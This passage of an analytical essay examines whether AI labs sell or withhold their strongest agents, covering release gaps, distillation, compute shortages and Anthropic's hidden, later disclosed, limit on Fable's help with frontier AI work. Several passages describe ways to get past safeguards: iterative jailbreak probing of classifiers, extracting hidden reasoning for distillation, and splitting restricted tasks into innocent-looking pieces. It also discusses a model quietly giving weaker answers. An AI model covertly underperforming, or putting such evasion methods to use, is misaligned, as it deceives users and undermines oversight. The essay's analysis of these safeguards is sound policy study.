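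The usual reply is that competitors would have good agents anyway. In early 2025 this was clearly true. Cursor, Windsurf, Devin and Aider were already available, and Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Latent Space that Anthropic's staff used all these kinds of tools. He was still writing most of his code with Cursor in May 2025, three months after Claude Code's release. If Anthropic had kept Claude Code to itself, its competitors would have missed only a bare terminal tool.

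OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since started selling their own agents. A lab that keeps its agent to itself now gives up the revenue, while most of its competitors can keep using the agents they already have. This is a strong reason to sell if the agents are about equally good.

But a lab can't make much money from an agent that is no better than the others. Patel pointed out to Amodei that a lab's profit margin depends on how good the alternatives are. Amodei expects labs to stay profitable partly because their models differ, even in what kinds of coding they do well. The more an agent stands out, the more customers will pay for it, and the more a competitor gains by buying it. Microsoft's engineers wanted Claude Code even though the company had Copilot.

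The reply is therefore strongest for ordinary coding agents, which several labs sell, and weakest for a new model that is clearly ahead of the rest. It may also weaken over time. If agents improve faster as they get better, the second-best agent may stop being a close substitute for the best one. Cherny told Fortune that Claude Code could be "the first product that actually just takes off", because it now writes, reviews and checks the security of its own code.

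## What does a lab gain over its rivals by holding agents back?

A lab that holds back its newest agent gives its own researchers exclusive use of it for a time. At Anthropic in 2026, this head start was roughly two to three months per model. It helps a lot if a lead in research agents tends to grow, but fairly little if rivals already have agents nearly as good.

### How a lead could grow

Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that labs have reason to keep their agents, partly because the lab with the best agents would build the next ones fastest and pull further ahead. By their account, a lab that could automate its researchers might go from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions. Kwon and Casper likewise think that automating scarce expertise gives a company advantages "too valuable to forego".

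A lab gains less by holding its agents back when its rivals have good agents of their own. Suppose a lab's agents make its models improve 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI, which is about what METR's figures imply for Anthropic. In three months, the lab makes as much progress as it would in 4.8 months without AI. A rival with no agents makes three months of progress, so the lab gains 1.8 months on it. But the main rivals all have agents. If a rival's agents make it 1.5 times as fast, the lab gains only 0.3 months, or about nine days.

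Even a large gain of this kind doesn't compound by itself. If the lab then sells the agent, both companies move at the same speed and the lead stays the same. A lead compounds only if being ahead makes the lab faster than its rival, for instance because its next agent is better and the rival can't use it. Rivals also tend to catch up, since it is easier to repeat a result once somebody has shown that it is possible. If *k* is the monthly growth from being ahead and *c* is the monthly rate of catching up, then:

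next month's lead = this month's lead × (1 + *k* − *c*)

Suppose a lab has a three-month lead that grows by *k* each month and shrinks by *c* as rivals catch up. With invented values, if *k* is 5% and *c* is zero, the lead grows to 5.4 months after a year. If *k* is 20% and *c* is still zero, it grows to almost 27 months. If *k* is 5% and *c* is 8%, it shrinks to 2.1 months.

Nobody knows how much a lab gains over its rivals by holding agents back. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence that agents speed up a lab, but not that the leader is pulling away. Other labs have agents too, and if all of them are speeding up by the same amount, none gains on the others.

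Stix and colleagues also call AI a "winner takes all" market, partly because a leading lab can serve a huge number of customers cheaply once it has trained a model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering one query costs only a few cents. This is a reason to sell, because a lab can't capture a market without selling in it.

### Distillation

Keeping a model internal also protects it from distillation, because competitors can't collect the outputs of a model that only the lab's staff can use.

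Anthropic has responded by making distillation harder rather than selling less. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its techniques in Claude Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic also now stops all API customers from editing Claude's earlier context, which distillers had done to try to extract Claude's reasoning.

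The three Chinese labs that Anthropic accused had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the new defences cut the data each account yields by 90%, the labs would need 240,000 accounts to collect the same amount. A 99% cut would require 2.4 million, which would be much harder to hide. Distillation is therefore probably a weaker reason to keep a model than it was, though a determined competitor may still find ways around the defences.

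### Scarce computing power

A processor serving a customer can't run an experiment at the same time, and large models need many processors. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos costs about five times more to use, which suggests it is about five times larger.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, citing the model's hacking ability. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that scarce computing power probably played a part too. Three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside harnesses such as OpenClaw. Anthropic's Boris Cherny explained that "capacity is a resource we manage thoughtfully". Claude.ai had also been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days, an availability of 98.73%.

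OpenAI was short of processors as well. On 24 March it closed Sora, its video generator, which was reportedly costing about $1 million a day and had earned $2.1 million in total. OpenAI said it needed the processors for coding and business customers, and for an unreleased model called Spud.

Most of this evidence shows labs moving processors from less profitable customers to more profitable ones, which is also how R&D World interprets it. Only one example shows a lab closing a product partly to free processors for an unreleased model. OpenAI did this for Spud, which it was reportedly close to launching.

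A lab that is short of processors can raise its prices instead of holding an agent back. Keeping the agent to save processors makes sense only if an hour on a processor is worth more to the lab's own researchers than the highest-paying customers would pay for it. This may be true for a few weeks after the lab finishes a large model, before it has made the model cheaper to run.

The shortage seems to ease as a model matures. In June, thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* warned that Claude subscriptions might soon exclude Fable 5 if demand was too high. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced that the new models were up to 30% faster than version 5.1 and cheaper, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

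### Have labs started to sell less?

Stix and colleagues expected that labs might "taper down" external deployment as their agents improved. They thought a growing number of systems would be used only internally, some for as long as they were in service.

So far, labs have mostly released their agents rather than holding them back. Anthropic released models of its most capable class to the public on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, the day after Anthropic announced that it would not sell Mythos Preview. Most of the coding agents that labs now sell did not exist or were barely on the market when Stix and colleagues were writing.

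Mythos Preview comes closest to what they predicted. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a lab did not at first release to the public at all. But Anthropic was worried that criminals would use it to break into software. It worked with some of the world's biggest technology firms to fix the flaws Mythos found, and a lab trying mainly to protect its lead would be unlikely to have started by working with those firms.

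Safe Superintelligence is a purer example. The lab announced in 2024 that its first and only product would be a safe superintelligence, so, as Stix and colleagues point out, it will very likely keep every earlier system inside the company. Such a lab has no customers to pay for its computing power, so it depends on investors until the product is ready.

Stix and colleagues were more accurate in expecting labs to stop sharing information about their best work. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat.

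Anthropic therefore sells its models but keeps secret how it makes them so quickly, which is sensible if it wants to stay ahead. Competitors who buy Claude get help with their research only while they keep paying Anthropic, but if they learned its methods, they could use them for years without paying anything.

### How long is the release gap?

Anthropic's unreleased models give the best measure of how far customers are behind a lab's own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed one of them, called Model 2. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Model 2 was better than Mythos 5, then the company's top public model.

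In November, METR disclosed two more models, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. These codenames are for outsiders, and METR understands that Anthropic uses different ones internally.

Four days after METR published its report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, this model is a variant of Model 3. It was therefore released between 6 and 14 weeks after training ended.

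The table compares these models with some earlier ones.

| Model | Ready inside the lab | Available to the public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Anthropic model | By May 2022 | Not by 30 November 2022 | At least 6 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2022 | March 2023 | 6 months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Late 2022 | Early 2024 | Over a year |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | By 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026, when Fable 5, a model of the same class, came out | At least 9 weeks |
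| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | June 2026 or later | 1 September 2026 | At most 3 months |
| Astra (OpenAI) | Probably late July 2026 | September 2026 or later | At least a month |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | Not by 5 November 2026 | Over 3 months |
| Model 3 (Anthropic) | August–September 2026 | 9 November 2026, as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 | 6–14 weeks |
| Model 4 (Anthropic) | September–October 2026 | Not by 9 November 2026 | Unknown |

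The first row relies on an Anthropic employee's statement, cited by Stix and colleagues, that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. METR's list includes a model called Unreleased 2022, which may be the same one.

The three-month limit for Fable 5.1 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026. Anthropic can't have finished training the model before then.

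For Astra, the starting date is Willison's guess from OpenAI's spending, and IDC was still describing it as a future model in September.

The end of training is also only an approximate date for first use. Anthropic reviews a model before staff can use it widely, which may shorten the true gap, but some researchers may work with an early version while training continues. Kwon and Casper expect internal systems, which don't need fixed versions for customers, to change more continuously than products, so it may become harder to give a single date for when a model was ready.

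Model 2 may never go on sale. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and a variant of Model 3 in November, but METR still counted Model 2 as unreleased. It could be one of the systems Stix and colleagues describe, which stay inside a company for as long as it uses them. A simpler explanation is that better models replaced Model 2 before it was worth preparing for customers.

### How much better are the models inside?

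The release gap matters more when the next model is much better. Mythos 5.2 scores almost five points higher than Mythos 5.1 on the AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark index. By thezvi's estimate, a five-point rise roughly doubles a model's chance of succeeding at a given task, though this can hold only for tasks the model usually fails, since a chance above 50% can't double.

While Anthropic's researchers had Model 3 and its customers had Fable 5.1, the researchers were nearly twice as likely as the customers to succeed at a hard task. Model 3 solved a clear majority of the problems in an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. The early version that METR tested was also stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released, because Anthropic limited some of its research skills before selling it.

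The difference grows and shrinks as models come out. It was large in October and much smaller after 9 November, since Model 4 is reasonably close to Model 3. It will probably be large again by the time a stronger model is ready internally.

Lab staff can also use the models far more than most customers can afford to. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, estimates that staff have something like 10,000 times as much computing power. The figure is loose but may not be absurd when the comparison is with an ordinary user. OpenAI's median researcher used over $600 of inference a day in August 2026, about 100 times what the average Claude Code customer paid per day of use in 2025. For the 90th-percentile researcher, the ratio is more than 1,000. A lab can keep this advantage even after releasing its newest model.

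### Is the gap growing or shrinking?

The gap in months has probably shrunk, from six or more for the 2022 models to mostly two to three in 2026. There are only a few examples, and the older gaps may have become public because they were unusually long. Competition is a likely reason for the change, since a lab that waits half a year now risks releasing an outdated model.

Customers get new models sooner than they used to, but they may still be about as far behind the lab in ability. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as they did in 2024 and most of 2025, they improve as much in two to three months as they did in four to six months then.

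### When does selling pay?

A lab can weigh these reasons against the benefits of selling, at least roughly. Selling an agent pays if:

profit + value of feedback > months rivals gain × value of a month's lead × share they could not buy elsewhere

"Months rivals gain" means the progress rivals would gain from the agent if they had nothing similar. The last term reduces this to the part they could not get from another lab's agent or a free one.

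The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a month's lead is worth $500 million to a lab, and the lab is deciding whether to sell an agent during the next three months or wait.

| What the lab could sell | Profit + feedback | Cost of helping rivals | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its harness | $50m + $100m = $150m | 1 month × $500m × 5% = $25m | Sell |
| Its newest model, at once | $600m + $100m = $700m | 2 months × $500m × 90% = $900m | Keep |
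| The same model, three months later | $600m + $100m = $700m | 2 months × $500m × 30% = $300m | Sell |

The harness is worth selling because a lab that withheld it would lose customers and barely slow its rivals, who could adapt the free Codex harness instead.

A new model may have no close substitute at first, but rivals' next models will usually reduce its advantage. In this example, the lab gains by waiting as long as rivals can get less than 30% of the benefit elsewhere.

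What a lab gains over its rivals by holding an agent back can vary widely by skill. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic software tasks. The next best model in R&D World's comparison, GPT-5.4, scored 57.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Mythos Preview scored 94.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. A rival could have bought nearly as good answers to science questions from Google, but nobody was selling comparable help with code, which an AI lab would probably want most.

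The result also depends heavily on how much a month's lead is worth. If it is worth $300 million, selling the newest model at once costs $540 million in lost advantage and brings in $700 million, so the lab should not wait. If it is worth $2 billion, the lab should still keep the model after three months, because selling it then would cost $1.2 billion in lost advantage.

Much of the disagreement about whether labs will sell their best agents comes from different estimates of how much a lab gains over its rivals by holding those agents back. Stix and colleagues think the gain could become enormous, because a lead in automated research would grow and might decide who builds artificial general intelligence first. Someone who expects rivals to catch up easily should expect a much smaller gain.

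The calculation leaves out the research that the lab could have done with the same processors, which should count against the profit from selling the agent. It also leaves out distillation, which increases the number of months that rivals gain, and the option of selling the agent with limits on its use for AI development, which may reduce that number.

The labs' actions fit this calculation fairly well. OpenAI published its harness while keeping Astra in-house. Google began selling AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers only after free systems of the same kind had appeared. Anthropic released a variant of Model 3 when it already had Model 4. But each lab also had other reasons to hold back, such as safety testing and the time needed to finish a product, so these examples don't show that any of them was deliberately protecting a lead.

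### What limits the advantage

Even if automated research eventually becomes far more valuable than sales, a lab needs revenue until then, so it can't keep its best agents to itself for long. It can hold them back for a few months because customers can keep buying the previous model.

Staff and ideas also move between companies, and keeping an agent internal doesn't prevent this. A researcher who joins a competitor will remember which experiments worked and which were a waste of time, even though they can't take the lab's model or computing cluster. In the formula for a growing lead, this raises *c*, the rate at which rivals catch up. If McCandlish is right that a description of what is driving the speedup would be a useful roadmap, a few well-informed people could take much of that roadmap to another lab.

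Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by some months. Once a similar open-weight model exists, a lab can no longer keep that level of ability from competitors by refusing to sell its own. This limits how long a lab benefits from withholding any particular model, but a lab that always has a newer one can still keep an advantage.

But the substitutes exist partly because labs sell their models. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the labs that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, publish open-weight models. If the leading labs all kept their newest models longer, open-weight models might take longer to catch up, and competitors would have less to buy elsewhere. A single lab can't achieve this alone, because its rivals can still buy or distill the other labs' models. It would give up its own sales and gain only its agent's lead over the next best one.

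## Can a lab sell an agent but withhold its help with building AI?

A lab that sells an agent can forbid customers to build rival models with it, block requests for help building them, or train the model to be worse at that work. Anthropic has done all three. Its first attempt at a technical limit, in June 2026, lasted about two days before protests forced a change.

### No-compete terms

No-compete terms are contract clauses that forbid customers from using a lab's models to build competing products or models. Anthropic's consumer terms, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), forbid using Claude to develop anything that competes with Anthropic's services, including developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". According to the essay, this could ban any AI research. On that reading, a student who asked Claude for help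 with a spam filter would be in breach. But the quoted words follow "including", so they may apply only to models that compete with Claude.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms similarly forbade customers to use its models' output to develop competing models, and Google's terms for the Gemini API forbade using the service to develop models that compete with it.

Labs enforce these terms mainly by cutting customers off. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, which made a coding tool, a few days' notice before ending most of its direct access to Claude. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf's users regained access to Claude.

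Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself about two months later. It said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, in breach of its terms, shortly before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor after SpaceX bought it is a similar case.

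In each case the lab knew who the customer was. It also chose whom to cut off, and engineers at Microsoft, a competitor, have kept using Claude Code. A contract is much less effective against a competitor that hides its identity, like the Chinese labs that Anthropic accuses of using fraudulent accounts. So many AI researchers use Claude Code that it is hard to pick out the few who work for a particular rival.

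### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, two months after giving the similar Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would instead answer queries on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this switch happened.

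There was a further topic, which Anthropic disclosed only on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic had also limited Fable's help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, the kind of model behind Claude and ChatGPT. It gave as examples:

- pretraining pipelines, the software that prepares data and feeds it to a new model during pretraining
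- distributed training infrastructure, which spreads one training run over many processors
- the design of accelerators, which are chips made for AI.

Fable would answer these requests less well, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic named three ways to do this. Software could change the prompt before it reached the model, for instance by adding an instruction. Anthropic could also use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the model's internal values while it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The third way is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so a lab can switch on the extra weights only for certain requests.

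Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still have affected those few organisations heavily. About 3% of their requests would have been affected if they sent 1% of all requests, and about 30% if they sent only 0.1%.

### Protest and reversal

AI researchers found the passage within hours. The developer Jonathon Ready warned in the title of a post, which Willison (2026) shared, that users would never know if Claude Fable stopped helping them.

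The critics included people who often side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limit "appalling" and "anti-science" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back people who use AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

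Neyshabur's example fits Fable's biology filter better. A cancer researcher has little need to design AI chips but is quite likely to ask about drug design, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional drug development because the filter blocks so much.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating, but thought that Anthropic was within its rights to use them and was being consistent. He did, however, consider the passage in the system card damaging.

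On 10 June Anthropic told Fortune that it would make the limit visible and apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers, the programs that separate allowed requests from restricted ones. On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the passage in the system card and noted the change at the front.

The visible version works differently in the apps and the API. According to Anthropic's revised card, the apps pass a flagged request to the newest Opus model and tell the user which model answered. The API returns a refusal with a reason, and developers can set up an automatic switch to another model.

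Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but not for the restriction, and it still withholds some of the help. That leaves Lambert's other complaint, about losing access to the best model for his work, unresolved. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect, who felt Anthropic was telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

### What the restriction covers now

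By autumn 2026, the restriction on Fable 5 and 5.1 covered a narrow set of tasks, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Its examples are distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, as fast as a particular chip allows. Pretraining pipelines are no longer listed, but the list is not complete, so Anthropic may still restrict them.

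Anthropic moved part of the limit into the model itself with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Help Net Security reports that during training Anthropic limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising kernels and improving the architecture of language models. In those areas Fable 5.2 is about as good as Opus 5.5, which belongs to a cheaper class of models. Anthropic says this did not make the model worse at ordinary coding as an agent.

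| Model | Work affected | What happens | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at release | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training, accelerator design | Fable gives a weaker answer | Nothing at the time |
| Fable 5, after the protest | The same | An Opus model answers, or the API refuses | That a switch or refusal happened |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, autumn 2026 | Distributed training, accelerator design, kernels for some unusual chips | The same | The same |
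| Fable 5.2 | Optimising kernels, improving model architectures | The model is less skilled than it could have been | Only what Anthropic has published about the model |

It is unclear whether the classifier for AI development still runs on Fable 5.2. Anthropic mentions only cybersecurity and biology safeguards at the start of the model's announcement. This is only weak evidence that the classifier was removed, because the Fable 5 announcement also left it out.

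As with the hidden limit, a user who asks for a faster kernel isn't told when training has made the model worse at writing one. But a limit built in by training is the same for everyone, so no program has to guess a user's purpose, and nobody gets worse help because it guessed wrong. Anyone can also use a benchmark to measure the model's skill at writing kernels, whereas a researcher could not have known whether a benchmark had triggered the hidden limit.

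The trained limit is also harder to get round than a classifier. A customer who fools a classifier gets the model's full ability, but Fable 5.2 has no stronger kernel-writing ability to expose. Because the limit is trained in, it also applies to Mythos 5.2, the version for vetted organisations. Anthropic's verification programmes let biologists and security firms apply for fewer restrictions, but neither programme is for AI research.

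thezvi thinks Anthropic may have made the released version weaker at AI research than the one METR tested, partly to stay below the twofold speedup threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic estimated the model's speedup at 1.88 times, and 32 of 100 recalculations gave 2 or more.

This is possible, but Anthropic would have gained very little from it, since it declared the threshold met the day after the release. Its stated reason, that these skills could accelerate AI development, is enough to explain the change.

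### Can a classifier recognise frontier work?

A university group training a small model on 16 processors and a lab training a huge one on 100,000 may both ask an agent why one processor keeps waiting for the others. Their code can look much alike. The projects differ mainly in size and purpose, which may not be clear from a single request.

Much safety research is close to the line between allowed and restricted work. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions work on safer pretraining, on later stages of training, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Its author asked many friends in safety research whether their work would trigger the hidden limit. Almost none could tell, so they were very hesitant to use Fable.

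The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a researcher may trigger one with a document rather than a question. One reader of the essay was using Fable to check some doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper. When the reader asked it to try to correct the mathematics, Fable switched to Opus 4.8. This was probably a false alarm, although the reader had technically asked for an improvement to AI research. The reader said the work was so good that they knew about the switch only from the notice.

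Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% shows that the original limit would rarely have affected the average user, but it doesn't show that the classifier was accurate. Suppose 100 of every million requests are really about frontier development, and the classifier catches 90 of them. The estimate implies that it flags 300 requests in total, so the other 210 are mistakes. Those mistakes affect only about one in 4,800 ordinary requests, but they make up 70% of the flags. If 300 requests in a million were really about frontier development, nearly all the flags could be right, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell which case is closer to the truth.

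In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its classifiers for AI development, biology and distillation had the three lowest false-positive rates, but it did not publish the rates. It had admitted in June that it put coverage before precision to release Fable sooner. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the model's safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

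Anthropic has at least two ways to do better. One is to restrict tasks that few ordinary researchers need done. Most people who train models use common chips with ready-made software, so somebody writing kernels for an unusual chip is more likely to work for a large developer. The other is to look at many requests together, as the safeguards on Fable 5.2 do to look for patterns of misuse. Anthropic can judge the size of a project much better from a month of requests than from one question about a slow processor.

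Looking for patterns requires storing what customers write, and some customers object. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it finds a violation. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted Fable 5 internally for this reason but still allowed other Claude models, for which Anthropic stores nothing. The storage rule did more to keep Fable from a competitor's engineers than the no-compete terms did.

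Anthropic is testing a version of the monitoring in which prompts and answers stay on the customer's systems. The first customers include Salesforce and Stripe. If it works well, companies with strict privacy rules will have less reason to avoid the model.

### Would a hidden limit have worked better?

A serious argument for secrecy is that it may make jailbreaks harder to find. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Attackers often find one by sending a prompt, seeing whether the safeguard blocks it, changing the prompt a little and trying again. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published a method of this kind that defeated some of Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The method needs a clear signal after each attempt, which a visible refusal provides but a slightly worse answer may not.

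This may also be why Anthropic expected more false alarms once the limit was visible. If attackers can test a classifier to find what it misses, a lab has to make it flag more requests to be safe.

But Anthropic uses visible switches for cyberattacks and biology, where a successful jailbreak could do more immediate harm. If secrecy were much safer, it would be odd to use it only for AI research. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* raises this puzzle but does not solve it.

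The essay's readers also disagreed about whether secrecy would fool other AI labs. One thought Chinese labs would recognise the weaker answers after a few hours of study and treat them as refusals, while ordinary users wouldn't notice. Another replied that someone who has never seen Fable's full ability in AI research can't easily tell when it is missing. That is a fair point about a single answer, but a lab with its own experts and test problems could probably find the pattern over thousands of answers, for example by comparing Fable with Opus 4.8 on the same tasks.

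Secrecy also removes the most useful source of corrections, which is user complaints. Complaints about wrong refusals have helped Anthropic make its earlier filters more accurate. Users cannot complain about a wrong decision they never see, and they would not notice if a lab gradually applied the limit to more topics.

The damage to trust would have reached well beyond the 0.03%, because anyone working near the restricted topics would have had to wonder whether a bad answer was a mistake or deliberate. Safety researchers found this especially uncomfortable because they fear models that appear to help while deliberately doing poor work, and Fable's maker would have made it behave this way on purpose.

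Anthropic has since also made repeated attacks more expensive by charging for requests that the AI-development, biology or distillation classifier refuses, even if the model has produced no output. Such refusals are free in other categories. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a 10,000-token prompt costs 10 cents, so 100,000 attempts would cost $10,000, which might stop a hobbyist but probably not a rival lab.

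### Protection against copying

Blocking requests about AI development would achieve little if a competitor could copy the whole model by distillation. The copy would have much of the original's skill without its safeguards, including any classifier Anthropic had put in front of the original.

Fable therefore has a separate classifier for distillation. Among other things, it screens for attempts to extract the model's full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. Distillers want the full reasoning because a model in training can learn more from worked steps than from an answer alone. Anthropic's newer block on editing Claude's earlier context also protects this reasoning.

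The defences and the trained limit support each other. A distiller who gets past every defence still can't copy a skill the model lacks, so a copy of Fable 5.2 would also write weaker kernels.

### How much does a restricted competitor lose?

A competitor that triggers the classifier still gets Opus 4.8, so it loses only Fable 5's advantage over that model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models. That advantage is large, but much smaller than the advantage of having an agent over having none.

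The competitor can also use Fable freely for everything outside the restricted topics, including much of the engineering work in which Anthropic found most of its own speedup from AI. A careful competitor might get help with some restricted work too, by splitting a task into pieces that each look ordinary, though a classifier that compares many requests would make this riskier.

A competitor that could not get Fable's help with a training system could instead ask a GPT or Gemini model, since OpenAI and Google appear to rely on contracts and on cutting off accounts rather than on a technical restriction of this kind. It would lose only whatever advantage Fable has over those models. In June, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* presented Fable as unusually restricted even apart from its limit on AI development.

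For these reasons, the restriction probably slows a well-funded rival only slightly. It may slow a small group more if that group subscribes to only one model and can't spare staff to work around the restriction.

### Is Anthropic right to restrict it?

Anthropic mainly fears speeding up other developers whose models are as dangerous as its own but who take fewer precautions. It admits it is unsure how serious this danger is. It also argues that contracts restrain only the companies that respect them, so a lab that relies on contracts alone helps the least scrupulous companies most.

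The second point is hard to dispute. The first depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the developers it slows down, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge of that. The restriction also affects careful developers and university researchers, because the classifier screens requests by task, regardless of the requester's precautions.

Safety and profit can also both give a lab reason to withhold this help. When Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions from METR's report, he cited both commercial sensitivity and the risk of speeding others up, according to ETV Bharat. Both reasons are probably sincere, but outsiders can't tell how much each one counts, and a lab that only wanted to hamper its rivals could give the same explanation.

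The objection about power is stronger than the one about motives, because it holds even if Anthropic means well. If Fable speeds up AI research, withholding that help makes it harder for other labs, universities and open-source developers to catch up. A small group at one company decides which research may use the best tools, while its own staff keep using them.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, wants the opposite of Anthropic's policy. In a proposal that also appears on Willison's blog, he says the lab with the best model should not use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else should be able to. He argues that under Anthropic's policy the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows.

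The effect of Howard's rule would depend on how far ahead the best model is. Suppose the best model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the next best makes it 1.5 times as fast. Under the rule, the leading lab works at 1.5 times the unassisted speed and its rivals at 1.6 times. The frontier then moves about 6% more slowly, and a rival needs 30 months to make up a lead of three months' unassisted work. If the best model instead makes research 3 times as fast, the leader's pace halves and the rival catches up in two months. Whichever lab is then in front has to stop using its own best model. So the rule would have the most effect when one lab was pulling away from the others, which is the situation Howard is worried about.

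The rule would also give the strongest research agent to every developer, including those whose carelessness worries Anthropic. It would be hard to follow, too. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a lab following the rule would have to use an older model for much of its daily work or separate frontier research from its other engineering, a distinction that Anthropic's classifier has trouble making for customers. The lab would at least know what its own projects were for, but outsiders would need something like METR's access to check that it was following the rule.

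## Is it safer to keep the strongest agents inside the lab?

Keeping an agent inside a lab stops most criminals and careless developers from using it. But it does little to prevent harm that the agent causes through its own actions, and can even add to it, because agents inside a lab often have wider access and weaker safeguards than the ones customers use. The best-known accidents with AI agents in 2026 happened while labs were training, testing or using the models themselves.

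### Time for defenders

The best example of a lab holding back a model for safety is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, but it is especially good at finding security flaws in software. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and criminals with the same model could have found them too.

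Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the partners used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among them, and the personal site mythos.one mentions $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 2 June that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic was then adding about 150 more organisations.

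A week later the public got Fable 5, the filtered model of the same class, and trusted partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer filters.

The public waited nine weeks for a model of this class, which helped only if defenders fixed the flaws they found. Anthropic wrote in June that fixing flaws had become slower than finding them. Some of the 10,000 flaws were probably still unfixed when Fable 5 came out, and from then on people depended partly on its filters for protection.

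OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar plan for Astra, which can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed the release to strengthen its safeguards and planned to offer the most advanced security skills only to a small group of testers at first. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

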